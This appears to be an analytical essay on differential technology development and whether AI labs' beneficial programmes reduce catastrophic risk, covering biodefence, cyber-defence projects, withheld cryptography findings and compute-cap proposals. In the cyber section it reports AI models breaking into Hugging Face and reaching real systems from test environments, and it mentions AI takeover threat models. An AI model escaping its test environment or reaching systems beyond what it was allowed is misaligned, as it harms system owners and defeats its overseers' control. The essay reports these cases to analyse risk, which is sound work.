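A gap between a danger and the defence against it doesn't always leave people unprotected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly compares the time between major changes in AI capability with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. It adds that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and that a company can hold a model back until better controls are ready.

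### Which uses would shorten the exposure?

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He matches each way an AI might take over the world with a defence. He calls for better cyber defence in case it breaks into computers; cleaner indoor air, early detection and fast vaccines in case it creates a plague; and better ways to check information in case it manipulates people.

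Some of these defences would also have everyday benefits. A filter that removes an engineered virus from the air in a school should also remove flu. Buterin thinks such overlap is common, because the science that helps people survive is closely related to the science that helps them thrive. If he is right, a company that looks for projects that both reduce risk and bring everyday benefits can often find them.

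Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concentrates on tools built with AI. Forethought, a research organisation, groups them by what they would help people do:

- foresee problems, for example with better forecasting and fact-checking
- cooperate, for example with automated negotiation or checks on whether countries are keeping to a treaty
- deal with particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research, securing computer systems or watching for pandemic viruses

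Forethought argues that developing a protective capability slightly sooner could matter a lot while AI is advancing quickly, since a few months could determine whether it arrives before the danger. It also warns that some tools for cooperation could help a small group gain and keep power.

The next table applies the theory to some possible uses. These are rough judgements, and a particular project could turn out differently.

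| Use | Everyday benefit | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treating dementia | Large | Little or none |
| Cheaper solar power | Large | Less risk from climate change, no effect on pandemics |
| Detecting new viruses early | Moderate | Lower, because outbreaks are easier to contain |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Small | Lower, because weapons are harder to make |
| Designing viruses for gene therapy | Large | Could be higher, because similar skills could produce a weapon |

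Almost any good project could count as reducing risk if the chain of causes is long enough. In Forethought's example, AI that improves harvests reduces the risk of a global catastrophe if hunger makes war more likely and war makes such a catastrophe more likely. But Forethought guesses that the most important tools will address the dangers more directly. Sandberg also thinks protective technologies are more likely to work if they act directly on the problem, have effects that people can measure without much argument, and improve on something that already exists.

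Commercial demand will speed up some protective technologies without any pledge. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, cites the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in its first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Buyers respond to such dangers because they face them directly. Nielsen argues that markets do much worse when a harm is slow, hard to measure, or spread among people who never bought the product.

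Forethought expects that outsiders could speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already working on them. It thinks they could speed up neglected applications by many months or even years. A lab's pledge would therefore change more if the lab worked on detecting pandemics than if it worked on a medical product that its rivals are also about to sell.

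Companies may prefer the medical product even when they aren't seeking profit. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people who want to do good tend to spend their effort on "feel-good projects". He expected this to be especially common with existential risks, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims. A company's annual report can feature patients who recovered, but not the people who would have died in a pandemic that a screening system prevented, because nobody can identify them.

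### Prediction and dual-use tools

Critics of the theory doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk. Sandberg gives examples of people who guessed wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber.

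Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about whether a technology is for attack or defence. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, a missile shield meant for defence, feared that a country protected from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence people's thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker if the victims don't have it. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

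Sandberg replies that prediction works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often disagree less about what would make it safer.

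However, Nielsen concedes that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, such as the next frontier model, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. The approach is therefore more useful for judging a system that screens DNA orders than a lab's claim that its new chatbot will benefit humanity. He doesn't offer a general solution, but he recommends that people with different views keep reassessing which projects reduce risk.

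Many tools are also dual-use, meaning they can protect or harm. Clancy, who studies innovation, quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought secret military science might be kept apart from open science for five years at most. Clancy points out that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. The whole exposed period in the worked example lasts five years.

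A dual-use tool's effect on risk depends on whether it brings forward the harmful capability or the defence by more. Suppose a biology model brings the harmful capability forward by a year. The risk rises from 14.1% to 15.4% if the model brings the defence forward by only six months, but falls to 11.5% if it brings the defence forward by two years. A lab can influence this after it has built the model, for example by giving vaccine researchers access some months before everyone else.

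Some protective technologies merely move the danger to other people. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, mentions large cars that protect their occupants but endanger people in smaller ones, and flood barriers that increase erosion on neighboring land. An AI system that defended only its owner's network might similarly lead attackers to target a hospital that couldn't afford one.

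### Competition

A lab or country that slows down may let a less careful rival go first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how competitors rush to deploy a risky technology because each knows that another may benefit from being first. But in a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when two countries are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

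The history of bans is also mixed. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it, and it is now an ordinary food. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. But a treaty banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. The data centres that train frontier models are large and visible, but many people want what they produce.

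Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans because some people would get around them. He notes that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

Speeding up a defence avoids much of this problem because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. If ten funders consider a good project and each has a 20% chance of recognising its value, there is an 89% chance that at least one pays for it. Sandberg calls this the positive side of the "unilateralist curse", where a harmful project goes ahead if just one of many well-meaning people mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. A lab can start work on detecting pandemics without waiting for its rivals.

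But speeding up defences may not be enough. Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism he received came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. They argue that there isn't time to build all the defences, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Suppose no amount of money could deliver the defence in the worked example before year 8. The risk would then be at least 11.5% unless somebody delayed the harmful capability or made its misuse less likely.

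Buterin accepts much of this criticism. He supports making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of relying on defence, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were four such weapons, and each defence had an independent 90% chance of being good enough, the chance that all four were good enough would be only 66%. Three good defences would still be better than none, and the paper acknowledges that defensive work could avoid some of the risks.

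### Profits from good uses

A beneficial use that isn't dangerous itself can still increase risk if it earns money that a lab spends on making its models more capable. Suppose the leading lab is four years from the harmful capability, and a health product adds 1% to its revenue. If the lab spends all of this on capability research, and the research goes 1% faster as a result, the harmful capability arrives about two weeks earlier and the risk in the worked example rises by 0.1 percentage points. If such products made the research 10% faster, the capability would arrive more than four months earlier and the risk would rise by about 0.9 points.

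These figures are probably too high for most products. Research tends to get harder as it advances, so 1% more money usually speeds it up by less than 1%. A lab that could raise the same money from investors would not need the health product to pay for its research. At a lab with revenue of $50 billion a year, a product would have to bring in $500 million a year to raise revenue by 1%.

Still, the worked example assumes that a profitable health project leaves the risk unchanged, and this effect means it may raise the risk slightly. A profitable defence has the same drawback, but it has to arrive only slightly more than two weeks early to make up for it. Safety work may have this drawback too. Nielsen and others think some research on AI alignment has plausibly sped up the development of more powerful systems.

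### The value of cures and growth

Curing a disease is valuable even if it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Companies mostly pledged to help with problems such as cancer and education, so a company that makes progress on cancer has kept its pledge. Slowing down would also mean that people die of diseases that faster research would have cured, which is partly why Buterin opposes a general slowdown.

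How much extra risk a cure is worth depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In the worked example, bringing the harmful capability forward by a year adds about 2.6 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would kill 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, the expected loss from that added risk is about 2 million lives, and a medical advance that saved more than that might be worth it. If it would kill everyone, the expected loss is about 200 million lives, not counting anyone not yet born.

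Clancy reaches a similar conclusion in a much more detailed study of whether faster science is good for the world, given the danger of engineered pandemics. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no chance that science will end civilisation, its benefits outweigh its dangers as long as they kill less than about 0.15% of people a year. In a world of 8 billion, that is about 12 million deaths a year, far more than the forecasters in the tournament expected.

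Once Clancy includes the possible end of civilisation, whether faster science does more harm than good depends on which forecasters one believes. The subject experts' estimates of the yearly risk of extinction were about 140 times those of the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. In one version of his model, the experts' estimates make faster science harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is enormously higher with the superforecasters' estimates, which Clancy leans towards. His study doesn't cover risks from AI, so it can't settle whether faster AI research is worth the danger.

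Some people think advanced AI is itself a protective technology. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up, because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating machines. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (2022) compares dangers that people face once, when a technology arrives, with dangers that continue every year, such as natural disasters. According to the paper, advanced AI is probably the largest one-off danger, so delaying it by a year might well reduce total risk. Delaying it by centuries probably would not, because other dangerous technologies would arrive in the meantime.

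Wealth may also make people safer. As they get richer, an extra holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on protection. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth raises the risk each year but can lower the total risk, because society becomes rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner. In the worked example, growth that brought the harmful capability forward one year and the defence forward two would cut the risk to 11.5%, while growth that brought the harmful capability forward two years and the defence forward one would raise it to 16.7%.

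Rich countries seem to spend more on safety as their economies grow. Clancy cites health's growing share of research spending and the rising cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. But health research includes dementia drugs as well as pandemic vaccines, so a larger health research budget does not necessarily produce pandemic defences sooner.

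## Do the labs' beneficial projects reduce risk?

The labs' projects in cyber defence and biosecurity probably reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while most of their work on health, jobs and communities leaves it about the same. Few of the defensive projects have published results, so this judgement is based mostly on how they are designed. The main exception is Anthropic's search for software flaws, where AI is finding flaws far faster than people are fixing them.

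The table applies the theory to ten programmes. An asterisk marks the judgements most open to dispute.

| Programme | Purpose | Size | Whose resources | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense | Defences against pandemics | Free model use, no stated value | OpenAI's compute | Brings defences forward* |
| GPT-Rosalind for general research | Biology and drug discovery | No stated value | OpenAI's compute | May speed up both a defence and a hazard* |
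| Project Glasswing | Finding flaws in important software | About 200 organisations | Anthropic's compute, partners' staff | Brings defences forward* |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Cyber defence of essential services | $1 billion, partly as subsidised access | OpenAI's compute and staff | Brings defences forward* |
| AI resilience | Biosecurity, cyber defence, model safety, young people | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation's money | Mostly brings defences forward |
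| AI for Alzheimer's | Treating and preventing disease | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation's money | Order unchanged |
| Public Data for Health | Open scientific data | More than $125 million | OpenAI Foundation's money | Order mostly unchanged* |
| Economic futures | Jobs and incomes | $250 million to start | OpenAI Foundation's money | Order unchanged |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | Community groups | $50 million | OpenAI Foundation's money | Order unchanged |
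| Beneficial Deployments | Health, life sciences, jobs, education | Free or cheaper Claude, no stated value | Anthropic's compute and staff | Order mostly unchanged |

The grants for Alzheimer's research, jobs and community groups are the easiest to judge, because none funds technology that protects people from pandemics, cyberattacks or dangerous AI. Siddarth and Zaremba (2026), in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, describe the jobs programme as an effort to build "secure and abundant economic futures". Secure incomes might make the world calmer and safer, but only through a long chain of causes.

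Public Data for Health is harder to classify. Its grants cover epidemiology, which could help contain outbreaks, and better data could speed up vaccine design. The same data could also help train more capable biology models, which attackers might use. Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team works mostly on everyday health and education, although faster outbreak reports could help contain an epidemic.

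### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of the model to build defences against biological threats. OpenAI also gave selected public health and biodefence agencies of the United States and its allies access to the model.

The first partners, named in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, work at different stages of an outbreak. Fourth Eon Biosecurity helps DNA manufacturers catch dangerous orders. It judges a sequence by what the sequence would do, so it may catch new designs missing from lists of known pathogens. This screening is almost purely defensive, since it makes a weapon harder to build and has few other uses. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help it find medical countermeasures.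 The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, wants to be able to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. Developing a vaccine faster wouldn't prevent an attack, but it could greatly reduce deaths.

It is less clear whether the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's project would reduce risk. The laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes faster, both to develop medicines and countermeasures and to study emerging biological threats. Studying a threat can show defenders what to prepare for, but it can also produce knowledge an attacker would want.

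OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* advertises the model's help with seeing how a variant changes a protein's function and with troubleshooting laboratory protocols, both of which could also be useful to somebody making a weapon. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that the capabilities that help scientists understand disease also matter for biological security. If vetting works, only defenders get the model, so the programme speeds up defence without bringing the danger forward. If the model or its results leak, the programme could speed up both.

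According to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks applicants about biosecurity and access controls and favours teams with a clear plan for sharing their results. Sharing makes sense for an air filter or a model of how flu spreads, but for work on dangerous proteins it may conflict with biosecurity and access controls.

OpenAI's launch announcement gives no budget or results, and its partners describe what they hope to test. The programme probably needed little extra R&D compute, because OpenAI had already released the model for drug discovery. It may still greatly help a small biosecurity company that couldn't have paid for access.

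### Project Glasswing and cyber defence

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic post, reports that about 150 more organisations have since joined, in sectors such as power, water and health care.

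Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of these, and some of Anthropic's figures come from a survey of only some partners.

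More information is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this code itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. The three counts below give very different impressions of how many flaws people have fixed.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 (14%) |
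| 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The November ledger figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, thinks they look like "a staggering failure". In the eight weeks to 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. But the 0.6% fix rate understates the project's results, because the ledger includes possible flaws that the model reported and no person has confirmed, and it omits some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. The newer figures in the last row, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security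 Issues* (2026), show a higher fix rate, but seven in eight flaws still have no confirmed fix.

Anthropic agrees that fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Many reports are also less useful than they look. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

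Fixing a small share of a program's flaws gives little protection against a capable attacker, who needs only one. Suppose an attacker's AI finds five serious flaws at random in a large program. If the defenders have already fixed 12% of the flaws, at least one of the five will almost certainly still work. If they have fixed 90%, there is a 59% chance that all five have been fixed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last fixes, which open-source projects are far from making.

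Companies with paid staff and control over their own code do much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These organisations may become safer while attackers turn to those that can't fix flaws as quickly.

OpenAI's largest defensive programme is meant for organisations of that kind. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised cyber models, training and technical support for essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that American operators come first. A week earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had published an open letter predicting more frequent and complicated attacks in the coming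 months. The letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), urged people to use "the defenders' window" to secure their systems. This is the timing argument from differential technology development, though the signatories are also among the companies hastening the danger.

The danger is already real. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Anthropic's *Security* page lists three cases in which a Claude model reached real systems from a test environment. Anthropic's access scheme for security professionals shows how hard it is to help defenders without also helping attackers. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with defensive access. For approved "red teams", who attack systems with the owners' permission, the safeguards blocked none, and the model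 completed 34. The safety of that access depends almost entirely on Anthropic approving the right people.

Whether the cyber programmes reduce risk therefore depends on what they are compared with. Now that such models exist, it is safer for defenders to use them early. But compared with a world in which the labs had not built the models, the programmes may only undo part of the harm. Anthropic argues that someone would have created the danger anyway, because many companies will soon have equally capable models. This is plausible, but each lab can make the same argument about the others.

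The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start was worth much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, other people could have found most of the same flaws, and Glasswing added less than it seems. The ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which gives his view some support. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

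VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which it takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if the programme had succeeded, because defenders would have patched the others in time.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

Wojciech Zaremba left research on frontier models in March 2026 to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. In early June, his *Resilience in the age of AI* set out four areas for its first grants: biosecurity, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

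The plans for biosecurity closely match the theory. Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose. In cyber defence, he expects to concentrate on important organisations that can't spend heavily on security. Large companies will pay for their own protection, so money for these organisations is more likely to fund protection that wouldn't otherwise exist.

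To make models safer, Zaremba proposes independent institutions to evaluate models, public systems to check that companies use them safely, and more alignment research. These could reduce the danger at its source. However, an evaluator that takes the Foundation's money would be judging a company in which the Foundation owns a large stake, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that company's board. Outsiders could treat an evaluator as independent only if it had secure funding and was free to publish.

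Zaremba wants research on how AI affects young people's learning, development and relationships. Parents and schools could well use this research, but it is unlikely to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as people added hydrants, insulated wires and building codes. But most of that protection came after cities had burned or workers had been electrocuted. Society could learn that way because it survived each disaster. The defence against an engineered pandemic has to be in place before it starts. Zaremba recognises part of this problem, noting that society took decades to become resilient to electricity and has only years to do the same for AI.

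In June the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and planned to name the recipients soon. In late September Zaremba's statement was still the latest news about the programme on the Foundation's website. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't tell how much goes to air filters and how much to research on teenagers. They can judge only the plan, which is better suited to reducing risk than anything in the 2023 pledges.

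### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Slowing a hazard can reduce risk as much as speeding up a defence. Anthropic tried to do both by giving Mythos Preview to defenders and withholding it from everyone else. In May 2026 the company said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it would not release the model generally until better safeguards existed.

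The labs have since withheld research findings as well. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. A software patch can't fix such flaws, so systems have to switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

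*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to go further and pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The labs have not broken the encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough compute. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it defends testing what models can do before release.

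*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people come to trust systems that survive attacks, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is common among cryptographers.

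Whether to do the research and whether to publish it are separate questions. Suppose other groups would need 18 months to find the weaknesses themselves but three months to use a published method, and most organisations need two years to switch to the new cryptography. Those organisations would be exposed for 21 months if the method were published and for six if it were kept secret. If a public warning that withheld the method persuaded them to switch within 18 months, they would not be exposed at all. The labs' approach of announcing the problem and hiding the method fits this reasoning well.

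It is harder to decide whether to continue the research. Two labs found weaknesses independently within months, which supports Goldwasser's view that others will too. But defenders already know the remedy, so they would learn little from better attacks on the old systems except how urgently to switch. Spies could also steal any further results. The case for continuing is much stronger for the new cryptography, which the whole internet is about to rely on. On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser judges that the attack they describe would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions", so publishing it gave defenders useful information at little risk.

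Even perfect secrecy about the method can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can keep them and read them once a method is available, whatever encryption the owners switch to later.

The labs' caution over cryptography probably reduces risk, but it is poor evidence that their pledges work, because they had other reasons to be cautious. They were dealing with a national security agency, and companies that helped criminals read bank traffic would face ruinous lawsuits. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which puts much more pressure on the labs than any pledge has.

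### How the projects compare with the 2023 promises

The 2023 White House commitments gave climate change, cancer and cyber threats as examples, and the labs' largest programmes best match cyber threats. Health also gets a lot of money, but more of it goes to Alzheimer's disease and general scientific data than to finding cancer early. Climate change is nearly absent from the ten programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's closest recent project is forecasting for small farmers, which may help them cope with bad weather but won't reduce emissions.

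The labs have also taken up pandemic defence, which was not among the 2023 examples. They now focus their defensive work on biology and hacking, where their own models have become dangerous. They seem to be responding more to what their models can do, and to public and official alarm about it, than to the 2023 examples. This is an improvement by the theory's standards.

A reasonable central guess is that a fifth of the Foundation's money goes to reducing risk. The five programmes in the table add up to about $655 million, of which the resilience programme's $130 million is 20%. The Foundation had reportedly approved about $1 billion by December, so the purpose of some $345 million is unclear. If none of that is for resilience, and a quarter of the known resilience grants don't count because they are for research on young people, the share is about 10%. If all of it is for resilience, and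 every resilience grant counts, the share is 48%.

Adding the companies' own programmes makes the answer much less certain.

| Money included | Total | For reducing risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's five programmes | $655 million | $130 million | 20% |
| The same, plus Daybreak at its announced value | $1,655 million | $1,130 million | 68% |
| The same, with Daybreak at 24% of its announced value | $895 million | $370 million | 41% |
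| The Foundation, Daybreak at full value, and Microsoft's $4 billion for schools and nonprofits | $5,655 million | $1,130 million | 20% |

The 24% is the cost of credits in the earlier invented example, and may be too low for Daybreak, which also includes training and support. The table leaves out Glasswing and Rosalind Biodefense because the companies' reports on them don't give a price for the access. It also counts all of Daybreak as risk-reducing, although protecting a town's water supply from ordinary criminals is valuable mainly for everyday reasons. Any single percentage depends mostly on what it includes, but the true share is probably between a fifth and two-thirds.

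### The case for health and science

The labs can reply that a health project needs no further justification. Mahajan and Trefethen argue for their data grants on the grounds that many of the remaining breakthroughs in preventing and treating disease will require new observations as well as better models. They do not present the grants as protection against catastrophe. If the grants lead to even one important drug, patients will benefit even if the order in which technologies are developed stays the same.

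This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only risk-reducing work counts, but it is weaker on how much of the spending should go to such work. Governments, charities and drug companies already spend heavily on disease, while far fewer donors pay for screening DNA orders or cleaning indoor air, so an extra $100 million would probably change more in those two fields.

The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, but it has not said how it will divide that sum between them. It could spend nearly all the money on either one and still keep its pledge.

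## What would make a pledge move resources?

A pledge is more likely to move chips if it promises a share of the lab's total compute, specifies which other use will shrink to make room, and lets someone outside the lab check. OpenAI's 20% promise had none of these features. It applied to a stock of chips that soon became a small part of the total, and it left the rest to quarterly budget reviews. Proposals from November 2026 are much more specific. They are mainly meant to make AI safer, but one would also more than double the share of compute that serves customers, including hospitals and scientists.

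### From a third of the budget to a cap on capability research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That is far more than the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic counted as safety research in July 2026, although a budget covers salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" could include a good deal of beneficial work.

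A minimum share for safety doesn't limit how much a lab spends on capability research, the work that makes models more capable. Suppose a lab spends 6% of its R&D budget on safety and the rest on capability research. It could double the budget, give a third of it to safety, and still spend about 40% more on capability research than before.

Larsen and Dean propose limiting capability research directly. They want labs to publish audited accounts of their compute and then shift that compute to other uses. Their example shows the same lab before and after the shift.

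| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| R&D that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The published figures add up to slightly less than 100%. Larsen and Dean also count customer use that feeds back into training as capability research, which brings its total to 66% before and 20% after.)

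They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% divides the compute for capability research by 4.4. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If its compute grows as fast as its spending, the amount used for capability research would return to its earlier level after about 13 months.

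A cap on a share therefore delays capability research but doesn't stop it. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to keep AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

A more modest proposal ties its deadline to how capable models are. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants labs to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

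The quarter is based on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of capital costs. To compare AI with nuclear power, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. If the worst AI attack so far did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, as ptd suggests, 147 times that would be roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. The ptd figure for Chernobyl is $700 billion.

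This reasoning is loose, as ptd admits. Nuclear plants spend most of their safety money on things like containment buildings rather than research, and nobody knows whether five points on the index double the danger. ptd also thinks 25% is obviously too little, and chose it as something labs might accept and build on. But a promise with a percentage and a trigger has a practical advantage over the pledges of 2023, because outsiders would know when it fell due.

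Labs could also agree to limit capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Labs would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Such a limit wouldn't by itself send compute to beneficial uses, although a lab waiting to cross one might have spare chips.

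### More compute for customers

Larsen and Dean's example would give beneficial uses much more compute, though that isn't its purpose. In it, customers' share of compute rises by 32 percentage points, or about 380,000 H100s at a lab with as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If health and science made up a tenth of customer use, they would gain about 38,000 H100s without a pledge. By comparison, Microsoft's $20 million in credits for American researchers would rent about 1,140 H100s for a year.

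The shift also fits differential technology development well, because it delays the next dangerous capability while vaccine researchers and security teams get more use out of existing models.

The cap also has drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for the next model, which might be much better at finding drugs. The lab would choose its customers mostly by what they pay, so advertisers might take more of the new capacity than hospitals. If the lab spent the revenue from those extra sales on chips, its capability researchers would get their capped share of a larger total.

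How much medical work a cap would allow depends on the definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and they want large cuts in the compute it covers to slow AI progress substantially. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it partly because they think labs should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and partly because giving customers access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

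Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt, among other things, narrow safety work and narrow product development. A lab's tool for reading scans might well qualify as a narrow product. But they say regulators could drop either exemption if its definition proved too hard to apply. Without the product exemption, the tool would compete with the next frontier model for the same capped supply of chips, and would probably lose. A cap is therefore more likely to help medicine if that exemption stays. Projects that need little compute are at less risk, since Westover and Sheffield think it hardly matters how the definition treats them.

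### Who should give up the compute?

A lab that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from customers or capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two options. It covers a dangerous 18-month period that starts when AI can automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At what Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of the lab's compute, safety research gets 5% and customers get 45%. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

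Capability advances at a rate proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it, and faster as the models doing the research improve. Halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it would otherwise be, so the lab finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in its total compute, it would finish 7.5 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge. Its speed, compared with full speed, is:

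learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

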